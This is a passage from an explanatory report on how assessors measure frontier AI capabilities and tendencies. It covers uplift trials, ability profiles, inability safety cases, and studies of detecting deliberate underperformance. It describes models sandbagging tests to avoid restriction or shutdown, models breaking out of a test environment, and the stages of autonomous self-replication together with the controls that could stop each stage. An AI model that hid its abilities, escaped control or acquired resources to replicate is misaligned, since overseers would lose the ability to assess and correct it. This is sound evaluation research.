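The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete plan. The Mythos group did significantly better than the control group, though that group had only six people. In an earlier trial, a group using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, better than the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain the difference, but results from small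 groups can also vary a lot.

### Uplift for experts

Anthropic's participants were trained biologists but not weapons specialists, and a team of specialists might use the same model differently. Experts have less to learn from a model but are better at catching its mistakes, so it isn't clear whether they gain more or less than novices. In the hacking trial, AI raised completion of the easiest attack by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds, though the evidence for a difference between the groups was limited.

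The choice of measure also affects whether AI appears to help novices or experts more. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 7% and an expert team's from 50% to 60%. The novice's risk ratio is higher (1.4, compared with 1.2 for the expert team), but the expert team gains 10 percentage points and the novice gains only two.

A one-sided test like the laboratory trial's would need about 300 teams per group to detect the expert team's gain with 80% power. It would need about 1,700 participants per group to detect the novice's gain, but students are much easier to find than teams of weapons specialists.

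METR's article adds that experts may already be good at established procedures, so a useful trial might have to involve new research, where success is harder to define. Such research could also be dangerous in itself and requires stricter oversight.

Developers therefore often rely on expert red-teaming instead. Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists test Mythos Preview, and they typically rated its help 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Several found the model most helpful in areas they knew least about, but one cautioned that they might have missed its mistakes there. Ratings can't show whether that happened, because this kind of red-teaming has no control group and nobody carries out the plan.

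## Locating a system's limits: ability profiles and outside resources

A test score describes a system's performance only on the tasks in the test. To predict whether the system will fail at a task that nobody has tried, an assessor has to put the system's ability and the task's difficulty on the same scale. Exam designers have long had to do this to compare students who took different exams, and their standard method is item response theory.

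### Item response theory

An "item" is a single question. The two-parameter version of the theory gives the probability that a test-taker answers it correctly:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The parameter a, called discrimination, sets how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5 whatever the value of a. For a test-taker with an ability of 3, the formula gives:

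| Difficulty of the item (b) | Probability if a = 1 | Probability if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty.

Exam designers usually estimate all these numbers together. They collect many people's answers to many items, then find the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely, so the results depend on who took the test. The method works well enough for people, because one large sample of students is much like the next, but the set of AI models changes every few months. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that researchers using a related method found different underlying abilities when they analysed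 a newer set of models.

A new item also has no difficulty value until enough test-takers have tried it. That is a serious drawback for an assessor evaluating an untested step in a threat model.

### How ADeLe builds an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues get around both problems by rating the difficulty of each question before any model answers it. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), works like this:

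1. Write a rubric for each of 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, with levels from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high) and three example questions for each level.
2. Have a language model, GPT-4o, rate every test question on every rubric.
3. Run the system on the questions and mark its answers.
4. For each kind of demand, plot the system's success rate at each level, using only questions on which no other demand has a higher rating.
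5. Fit a logistic curve to the points and find the level at which the system succeeds half the time. That level is its ability score.

Eleven of the rubrics cover thinking skills, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A question with ten easy sums takes no more mathematical skill than a question with one, but it gives ten chances to make a mistake. The researchers also recorded how hard each answer would be to guess.

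GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. The 18 ability scores together make up a system's ability profile.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It could still fail half of the questions at that level, so an ability score does not show that a system is reliable up to that level. The score came from 3,785 questions, of which the model answered 62% correctly. If the researchers had included the hardest questions 500 times, the model's average would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability score, would have stayed the same.

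### From a profile to a prediction

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a system whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The names in this table were added for illustration.

| | Ability | Demand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding other minds | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Knowledge of natural science | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 1 | +3 |
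| Spatial reasoning | 2 | 0 | +2 |

This comparison predicts that the system will fail, because its scientific knowledge is two levels below what the question demands. Averages would obscure this gap, because the system's mean ability (2.25) exceeds the question's mean demand (1.25). The system might succeed if its developer trained it on more science, or if someone reworded the question to include the missing facts.

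This reasoning assumes that a strength can't make up for a weakness, which is not always true. A system that reasons well may be able to work out a formula it doesn't know, but it can't work out an arbitrary fact such as a password. The assumption makes a large difference to the predicted chance of success. Suppose a = 1 for both abilities that the question requires. If reasoning can fully compensate for missing knowledge, the differences add up to +1 and the chance is σ(1), or 73%. If the system has to meet each demand separately, the chance is σ(−2) × σ(3), or about 11%. The profile doesn't show which calculation is right.

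Zhou and colleagues therefore made their main predictions with random forests, programs that combine many decision trees, instead of comparing the numbers by hand. They trained one for each of 15 models to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They compared this method with two others that worked from the question's wording. One used a random forest with word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as numbers, and the other used a small Llama model further trained for the purpose.

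The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that the method predicts a higher chance of success on a randomly chosen question the model got right than on one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Further-trained Llama |
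|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training data | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the Llama predictor did as well as the random forest that used the demand ratings, but it took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. The ratings helped most on unfamiliar benchmarks, which are closer to an assessor's situation. The probabilities based on them were also more accurate there, differing from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama predictor.

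The advantage was much smaller for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1. Its AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.710 with demand ratings and 0.704 with the Llama predictor, compared with 0.826 and 0.740 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for reasoning models partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since a predictor can't learn where a model fails if the model rarely fails.

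That shortage matters more for current systems. All 15 models, which also included older OpenAI models and versions of Llama and DeepSeek, are far behind the frontier of late 2026, and o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly. Some ability scores were above 5, the top of the rated range. Scores that high depend partly on the curve's built-in assumption that every system's success rate falls to zero by level 20. The researchers propose more rubrics for levels 5 to 10, which would also require harder questions.

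*Nature* published the study under the same title in 2026. In the supplement, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) also use two other models as annotators and apply the ratings to 20 more benchmarks that others had used to argue about whether AI can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the research, explains that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the second demands more. It also reports that the method predicts success with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure is close to the 2025 paper's AUROCs for familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87), but an AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct. Even if 88% is the share of correct predictions, always predicting success for GPT-4o would have been right 71% of the time.

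### What the ratings leave out

GPT-4o produced the ratings, and it may misjudge what a question requires. As a check, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people rating each one, and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is the usual threshold. But they acknowledge that some questions were beyond their expertise. Agreement on those questions is weaker evidence, because the people and the model could easily make the same mistake about a subject that neither understands. GPT-4o also helped to mark the answers and was one of the 15 models tested, so its errors could affect the results in more than one way.

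The questions are all in text and have answers that a program can check. Almost none of them require a system to act, see what happens and change its plan. A profile may therefore show that a model knows enough about networks to attack a hospital without showing whether it could keep an attack going for ten hours. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to extend the rubrics to other kinds of system and to propensities.

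An assessor can still apply the approach to a threat model by rating each bottleneck and comparing the ratings with the system's ability profile. The comparison would suggest which missing ability to test next. For a long agent task, the comparison would be a poor substitute for running the test.

### What a level means in human terms

"Human-level" is a vague description, because a benchmark's human score might come from schoolchildren, online workers or professors. Zhou and colleagues intended each level on their scales to be roughly ten times as rare as the one below, so that about a tenth as many people could answer the questions. This was only a rule of thumb. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to measure the real ratio for each ability. They define the level of a question as:

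L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that could answer the question, and B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. A threat model depends heavily on B. If B is 10, one person in 10,000 can answer a level-4 question, or about 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people. If B is 5, the share is one in 625, or nearly 13 million people. A system that reaches level 4 would add much less risk if 13 million people already had the skill than if 800,000 did.

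Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues started with results from five public sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They gave a language model each question, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, and asked it to estimate the rate for the whole world. They told it to allow for age, schooling, language, health and how much people forget after leaving school.

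To check the method, the researchers had the model use a subgroup's results to estimate those of the full sample, which they already knew. With the best versions of their instructions, the errors were small and the questions mostly stayed in the right order of difficulty. The check is useful, but estimating results for everyone who took a test from one group of test-takers is easier than estimating results for the whole world from everyone who took it. School tests also contain few questions that only one person in 100,000 could answer, which is the level of difficulty that matters for the most dangerous skills.

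After the adjustment, current AI models ranked higher relative to humans in knowledge than in the other abilities. An attacker who already knows the subject might therefore gain less from a model than its overall score suggests.

### Limits outside the model

An ability profile also depends on the test conditions. Zhou and colleagues limited most models to 2,000 tokens per answer and reasoning models to 16,384, and they ran o1 on its "low" effort setting. The o1 profile therefore describes the model with fairly limited computation, and the model might perform better with more.

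The software around a model can also change its limits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares models in a basic agent program with models in the best programs built by outside developers. In late 2024, the better software raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%. New models in the basic program did not match the previous generation's best agents. The gap later narrowed, but the institute could not tell whether better software had stopped helping or the tasks had become too easy.

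An assessor therefore has to record the system's resources along with its abilities, and ask who could change them.

| Resource | What to record | How the limit could move with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | What the agent can read, run and contact | A developer connects it to a web browser |
| Permissions | Which actions need a person's approval | The owner turns approval off |
| Money | How much the agent can spend, and on what | The owner raises the limit on its payment card |
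| Computing budget | How long it can run, and how many copies can run at once | A user pays for longer runs |

A missing permission limits a system more strictly than a weak ability does. A system whose reasoning falls slightly short of what a task requires will still succeed some of the time, but an agent without permission to release a payment can't release one, however often it tries, unless it finds a way around the control. This kind of limit is easy to describe and often reliable, but someone can remove it by changing a setting.

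When the AI system is the threat actor, there is no criminal to supply what it lacks, so the assessor has to work out which resources the system would need to obtain for itself.

### Testing the parts of autonomous replication

Autonomous replication is the clearest example of an ability that depends on outside resources, because almost everything it requires is outside the model. A system replicates autonomously if it sets up a working copy of itself without a person's help. A copy running beyond the developer's reach would be a full escape.

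AISI's RepliBench tests the component skills separately, in controlled and simplified settings. Its 20 tests include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI reports a trend for 11 of the tests and groups these into four stages. The table lists them with the resource at stake and the kind of control that could stop each one.

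| Stage | What the system would have to obtain | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | A copy of its own model files | The developer's security |
| Obtaining computing power | Suitable machines, and usually money to pay for them | Identity checks, spending limits and fraud detection |
| Replicating onto the machines | A working installation | Technical difficulty, and restrictions on what the machines can run |
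| Persisting | Continued access after someone notices | Monitoring, and providers that close accounts |

The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on the 11 tests. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best on simplified versions of the early tasks (obtaining money and computing power) but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. AISI concluded that these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

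A system that averages 60% across the stages of replication can have a much lower chance of replicating, because it has to complete every stage. Suppose the stages are independent and the system gets one attempt at each. If it has a 60% chance at each of the four stages, its chance of completing them all is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If it has a 90% chance at two stages and 30% at the other two, the average is still 60%, but the chance of completing all four falls to about 7%. Retries would raise these figures, and the need to stay unnoticed would lower them. RepliBench tests the skills separately, so it can't measure the net effect.

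The conclusion about real conditions is based on results from the third quarter of 2025, and the later stages may no longer stop frontier models in late 2026. Models have since broken out of a test environment and taken over AISI's hardest simulated network. Neither is replication, but both involve gaining access to machines and working on them without help, which the 2025 models did poorly.

The stages also help in assessing a particular product, such as the AI agent that pays the small firm's bills. If the agent uses a model on the developer's servers, it has access to money but not to its own weights, so the developer's security is probably the main obstacle. If the owner instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on the office computer, the weights are on the same machine as the agent, and anyone can download another copy. The first stage offers almost no protection in that case,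 even if both models have identical ability profiles. The assessor would have to look harder at what the agent can buy, which outside machines it can reach, and whether anyone would notice a second copy running.

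## Deciding whether a failed test shows inability

When a system fails a dangerous-capability test, its developer would like to conclude that it can't do the dangerous thing. This is called an inability argument, and it is the simplest case a developer can make for releasing a model. If a model can't help anyone attack a hospital, its behavior and the quality of its safeguards hardly matter for that risk.

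A developer can set the argument out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the standard steps of an inability argument for AI:

1. A red team lists the ways in which people, or the system itself, could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted the system.
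2. The team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out any of those plans.
3. The system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at these tasks.
5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks while it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.

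Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply this to hacking. In their example, the developer claims that a model cannot raise a technical person with no security expertise to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding software flaws and one for exploiting them. The template also lists "defeaters", or reasons the evidence might not support a claim. One is that the evaluators may have a commercial reason to choose tasks the model does badly on.

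If any of the five steps is wrong, the argument no longer shows that the system is harmless, though it might still be. If a developer is 90% sure of each step, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that later versions should attach probabilities.

### How many failures are enough

"The system failed" usually means that it failed every time in a limited number of attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

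highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a 95% upper confidence bound. If the true rate were any higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten more attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

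If a system fails all 20 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That would probably be good enough for a criminal who can try ten times. Ruling out a rate of 1% at the same confidence takes about 300 attempts without a success. For more than about 20 attempts, all of them failures, the upper limit on the success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

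Anthropic ran each of its autonomous AI research tests 30 times on Claude Opus 4.6. If a model failed all 30, its success rate could still be almost 10%. More attempts are affordable for short questions but not always for simulated attacks. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $429, so 300 runs at that price would cost nearly $129,000.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Twenty failed attacks on one simulated network are evidence about that network, but another may have a flaw that the model can exploit every time. Partial progress gives some extra information. A model that always gets stuck at the second of 32 steps is probably further from succeeding than one that always gets stuck at the thirtieth, although the formula gives the same bound for both.

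### Whether the testers brought out the system's best

Repeating a test helps little if the setup is poor each time. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a system's best performance through prompts, tools, training or computing budget. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows how much difference it can make.

A model can fail a test with standard software and pass it with better tools. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. The threshold is a 300-fold speedup, which Anthropic considers equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. With experimental agent software, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup, more than double its result with the standard software. The standard result must therefore have been below 214-fold, so testers who used only that software would have concluded that the model fell short. This is one task, and the gain may be much smaller on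 others.

**Fine-tuning.** *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied models that researchers had deliberately trained to underperform. Fine-tuning these models on a single correctly answered test question restored their full performance. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that nobody had trained to underperform.

In AISI's hacking tests, the newest models succeed more often without the usual token limit, so some failures under the limit show only that the model ran out of tokens.

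A model may also fail because it refuses. On three of Anthropic's weapons-related tests, later training versions of Opus 4.6 scored worse than earlier ones because they refused more often. A "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic trained without the usual safeguards, did not refuse and scored highly. Developers test such versions because an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

Testers can sometimes tell that they have failed to bring out a model's ability. Anthropic tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could time rare harmful actions so that testing would miss them. The test so clearly failed to bring out the model's ability that Anthropic had little confidence in the result, and it had no replacement test ready. An assessor should treat a result like this as missing evidence, not as a low score.

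How hard testers should try depends on the attacker in the threat model. Goemans and colleagues suggest that limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker. For a more capable attacker, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and training until they see no accidental failures and further work gains them little. Even then, a state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers can't match.

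### Safety margins

Testers can't try every improvement that might raise a model's score, so developers leave a margin between the test result that triggers concern and the level they believe is dangerous. For example, if better software might double a model's score, the developer could set the threshold for concern at half the dangerous score. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds for this reason. It is hard to decide how wide the margin should be because nobody knows how much next year's tools will raise scores.

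To avoid underestimating Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested versions of the model from different points in training and counted the best score that any of them achieved. For most of the autonomy tests, it reported the best of 30 attempts. It also asked staff what the model could already do and what it could do after three more months of improvements to its tools.

A margin can also change when a developer revises a threshold. For its virus-protocol trial, Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 critical failures per plan would be an important warning sign. It later lowered the threshold to 1.8, after experts advised that this better reflected what would stop people in a laboratory. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, above both thresholds. The later Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, below the original threshold but above the new one.

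The new figure may well be more realistic, since a plan with four critical failures still doesn't work, but the old one gave an earlier warning. Reporting results against both would show readers how much of the margin a model has used up.

### Whether the tasks stand for the threat

A model can fail a task after excellent elicitation and still be dangerous if the task is a poor stand-in for a real attack. For example, a model that fails to exploit a difficult software flaw might still break into a hospital's network using an exposed password. Failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the real attack requires the same ability.

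Developers can't test every route, so Goemans and colleagues advise them to test at least the easiest ones. If a model can't help with the least sophisticated attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones. That inference is weaker for AI systems than for people, because a model might fail at something an apprentice finds simple but solve a problem that takes an expert days.

Testers don't know every route. Governments may keep methods of attack secret, and testers can't write tests for attacks that no one has thought of. For new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the model quickly, neither of which works well for an open-weight model.

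Even known threats can be hard to test for. Anthropic acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of the attackers who might use Opus 4.6 to develop weapons, partly because it couldn't access restricted information. One of its tests asks questions that require creative thinking about biology. Anthropic expects that a model with a low score couldn't help invent a biological weapon, but doesn't know what score would be worrying. Opus 4.6 scored 60%, while biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions, so the test could no longer help show that the model lacks this ability.

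A developer can avoid some of this work by arguing that a new model is no more capable than one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. But a model that is no more capable overall can still be better at the one thing an attacker needs. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection to an earlier comparison between Opus 4.8 and Mythos. The comparison required Opus 4.8 to be no better than Mythos at anything relevant, but it did better on two of the biological and chemical tests. Anthropic gave those results little weight.

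### Sandbagging

A system might also score low because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test, perhaps because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it or shut it down. To underperform only in tests, a system would need some ability to recognise that it is being tested. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of such deception. By late 2025, Taylor and colleagues judged that frontier models already had many of the abilities that sandbagging requires.

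Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested how well people can detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. A second team had to work out which ones, without knowing how the first team had made them.

The second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mislabelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. It then had up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of two and a half expected from random guessing.

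Training brought both sandbagging models up to their full performance, but it was a poor way to identify them because some of the honest models also improved.

To argue that a model lacks an ability, an assessor needs to know the best score it can reach. If its scores differ between tests, the assessor can use the higher one without knowing why the other was lower. The reason does matter a great deal when judging the model's behaviour, because a system that hides its abilities may be deceptive in other ways.

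The training worked only with examples from the test on which the model was underperforming, so someone has to supply correct answers. That is much easier for a quiz than for an attack lasting several days. The sandbagging was also artificially induced, and a model that chose to underperform on its own might resist the training, or might reveal what it was doing by writing out its reasoning. The study covered only a few models and one team of investigators, so its results can't establish a general detection rate.

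Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 in two ways:

- It had another model check 1,000 test transcripts for signs such as refusals and deliberate mistakes, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging.
- It searched about 200 tasks for cases where the model got clearly worse during training, and found eight. Most had ordinary explanations, such as refusals. Anthropic did not fully understand two of them, though a brief investigation suggested harmless causes.

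These checks could catch obvious sandbagging, but reading transcripts was one of the methods that failed in Taylor and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software used to test that same model and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this created a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but a model with harmful aims could use such access to influence its own assessment.

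### The trouble developers report

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to argue that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. In February it concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the more severe of its weapons thresholds, which according to Zhang concerned help for "moderately-resourced state programs", but this conclusion was less clear than the company wanted. Anthropic warned in the system card that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" with its existing methods.

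Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for AI research, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they were no longer useful for ruling out that it had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. At first, 11 thought the model was unlikely to be able to replace such a researcher within three months, three thought it was likely, and two thought it already could.

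Anthropic then contacted the five who disagreed with the majority. It found that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as none out of 16. Their clarifications may have been sincere, but Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the other 11. If it questioned only the five, the count could only fall.

Anthropic also prepared a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage work from within, partly to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective" judgements of ability. That report put the risk at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's later August *Risk Report* (2026) still includes the inability claim that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The first limitation it lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

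Other developers have run into the same difficulty. OpenAI can't make a general argument that Astra, which it has placed at its "Critical" level, is unable to hack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using safety cases together with several layers of protection, including isolation, monitoring and training for good behaviour. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety documents, notes that Google could not rule out various thresholds for that model.

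Developers still make narrower inability claims. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but as falling short of Anthropic's threshold for new ones. Its argument is that several weaknesses still limit how well the model can replace scarce experts. This argument will no longer hold once a model overcomes those weaknesses.

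### Can tests show that a system is safe?

David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). He did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future.

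One success proves that a system can do a task, but even a hundred failures only make a high success rate less likely. Krueger was talking about superintelligent AI, meaning systems much smarter than people at everything. An inability argument for such a system would probably fail at the first step, because people could not list all the strategies open to something that can out-think them.

Zhang applies Krueger's remark to the misuse of existing open-weight models. Attackers in misuse cases are human, and assessors know more about their methods, so assessors have more room to make limited claims. Zhang proposes specifying the attacker before testing, which at least makes clear whom a negative result covers.

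The Frontier Model Forum says that comparing a model with an older one, testing it on a bottleneck or simulating an attack can each show that the model's risk is low enough even without safeguards. Each method supports a claim about particular harms and attackers.

In the hospital example, a bounded claim might read: "In 300 attempts, using the best agent software available in October 2026 and $500 of computing per attempt, the model never reached the patient records on simulated networks like those of regional hospitals." That result would be good evidence that the model succeeds less than about 1% of the time under those conditions. It would be weak evidence about how often the model would succeed for criminals who already have a stolen password, and evaluators would need to check the claim again when better agent software appeared.

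Someone deciding whether to release a model can use such claims if the conclusion states their limits, though Krueger is right that no collection of them proves a system safe in general. They are most useful for a model that the developer hosts, because the developer can repeat the tests and strengthen the safeguards as tools improve. For an open-weight model, the claim has to remain true however anyone later improves any copy.

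## Measuring what a system tends to do

A system that could take over a hospital's network might never try unless asked. An assessor therefore needs to measure the system's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its abilities to judge the risk of loss of control. The usual formulas for ability fit propensities poorly because they rest on the assumption that more is always better.

The agent that pays a small firm's bills can fail by paying an altered invoice without asking, or by asking about every invoice and leaving suppliers unpaid. The right amount of caution depends on the task.

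### A band in place of a difficulty level

In item response theory, a question has one difficulty level, and the chance of success keeps rising as ability rises above it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead give each question two limits, b_l and b_u. A system is likely to succeed if its tendency, θ, lies between them. A θ of zero is neutral, while −3 and +3 are opposite extremes.

One example is a system that has to pick the pot with more money but may prefer red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference for red leads to the wrong choice, so that question has a wider band. A system that prefers blue should get both questions right, however narrow the band.

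The formula multiplies two logistic curves, one for each edge of the band, and rescales the result:

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

r = (b_u − b_l) / 2

a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1

Here σ is the logistic function, r is half the width of the band, and a sets how sharply success falls at the edges. The first curve is low when the system has too little of the tendency, and the second is low when it has too much.

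For a band of [−2, 4] with a = 1, r is 3 and a′ is exp(1/3), or about 1.40. The formula then gives:

| Tendency (θ) | Position | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | Well below the band | 0.06 |
| −3 | Just below it | 0.20 |
| −2 | Lower edge | 0.52 |
| −1 | Inside | 0.83 |
| 1 | Middle | 1.00 |
| 3 | Inside | 0.83 |
| 4 | Upper edge | 0.52 |
| 6 | Well above the band | 0.06 |

The rescaling matters most for narrow bands. Without it, a system in the middle of the band [0, 1] would have only a 39% chance of success with a = 1, even though its tendency is ideal for the question. Dividing by σ(a′r)² raises the peak to 1, and using a′ in place of a keeps the probability at the edges close to one half. If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that no amount of the tendency is too much, the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

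To estimate a system's θ, the researchers ask it many questions with known bands and find the value that makes its right and wrong answers most likely. If a system gets questions with bands [−3, 1] and [−2, 3] right but fails one with the band [0, 3], its tendency is probably between −2 and 0. Three questions would give only a rough estimate, so the researchers wrote about 250 for each tendency.

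### What the model predicts

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They made the questions easy so that wrong answers would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of skill. Each question had three options. Two appealed to systems with opposite tendencies, and the third was a poor choice for any system.

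The 12 models came from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The researchers ran each model without special instructions and then with seven instructions that pushed it towards levels from −3 to +3. In most cases the measured tendency correlated with the instructed level at 0.9 or more. On introversion, GPT-4o followed the instructions less closely (0.60), and Nvidia's Nemotron hardly followed them at all (0.12).

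Some models had strong tendencies without any instructions. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is close to the most reckless level on the scale. But a single sentence in a system prompt can greatly change the tendencies of most of these models, so a measured tendency describes a model together with its instructions. An assessor who tests a model under one prompt can't assume the product built on it will behave the same way.

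The researchers also tested whether information about propensities improves predictions of success on other tasks. They used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, so the right response to those was to decline. For models told to be neutral, a program that used only the 18 ADeLe ratings of what each question demands predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.673. Adding ratings for the four propensities raised this to 0.693. On six ordinary benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the program predicted results on a benchmark it had not been trained on, and almost zero on benchmarks it had been trained on.

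These improvements are small, and they came from exams and quizzes, where tendencies probably matter less than they do for an agent that can act freely for hours and use a bank account. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect tendencies to matter more in long tasks and social settings, but they have not yet tested this.

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released a much larger set of questions for the same method. It covers 28 propensities in five groups:

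- **Survival:** risk aversion and impatience for rewards.
- **Needs:** such as the need for power or achievement.
- **Personality:** the five traits that psychologists commonly use, such as conscientiousness.
- **Influence:** including altruism, competitiveness and Machiavellianism.
- **Values:** such as tradition, security and conformity.

One example in the rubric for cooperativeness offers a choice between using a shared computing cluster, which would finish a job in an hour, and working alone, which would take five hours and lose a $500 fee. A system has to be fairly averse to teamwork to choose working alone. Each of the 8,376 questions tests for a tendency in one direction only, so an assessor needs questions for both directions to find out whether a system has too little or too much of that tendency.

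GPT-4o wrote the questions and recorded the intended band for each. GPT-5.1 then rated each question's band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. Agreement was much worse for some propensities, such as universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), where both limits were within one level for only 54.4%.

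Agreement between two language models is weak evidence that a band is right, since both used the same rubric and had no independent answer to check against. Romero and colleagues have not used the battery to estimate any system's propensities. They also warn that borrowing traits from human psychology may suggest causes that don't exist in an AI system. For now, an assessor can use the battery to look for unusual tendencies but not to predict harm.

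### Preferences inferred from choices

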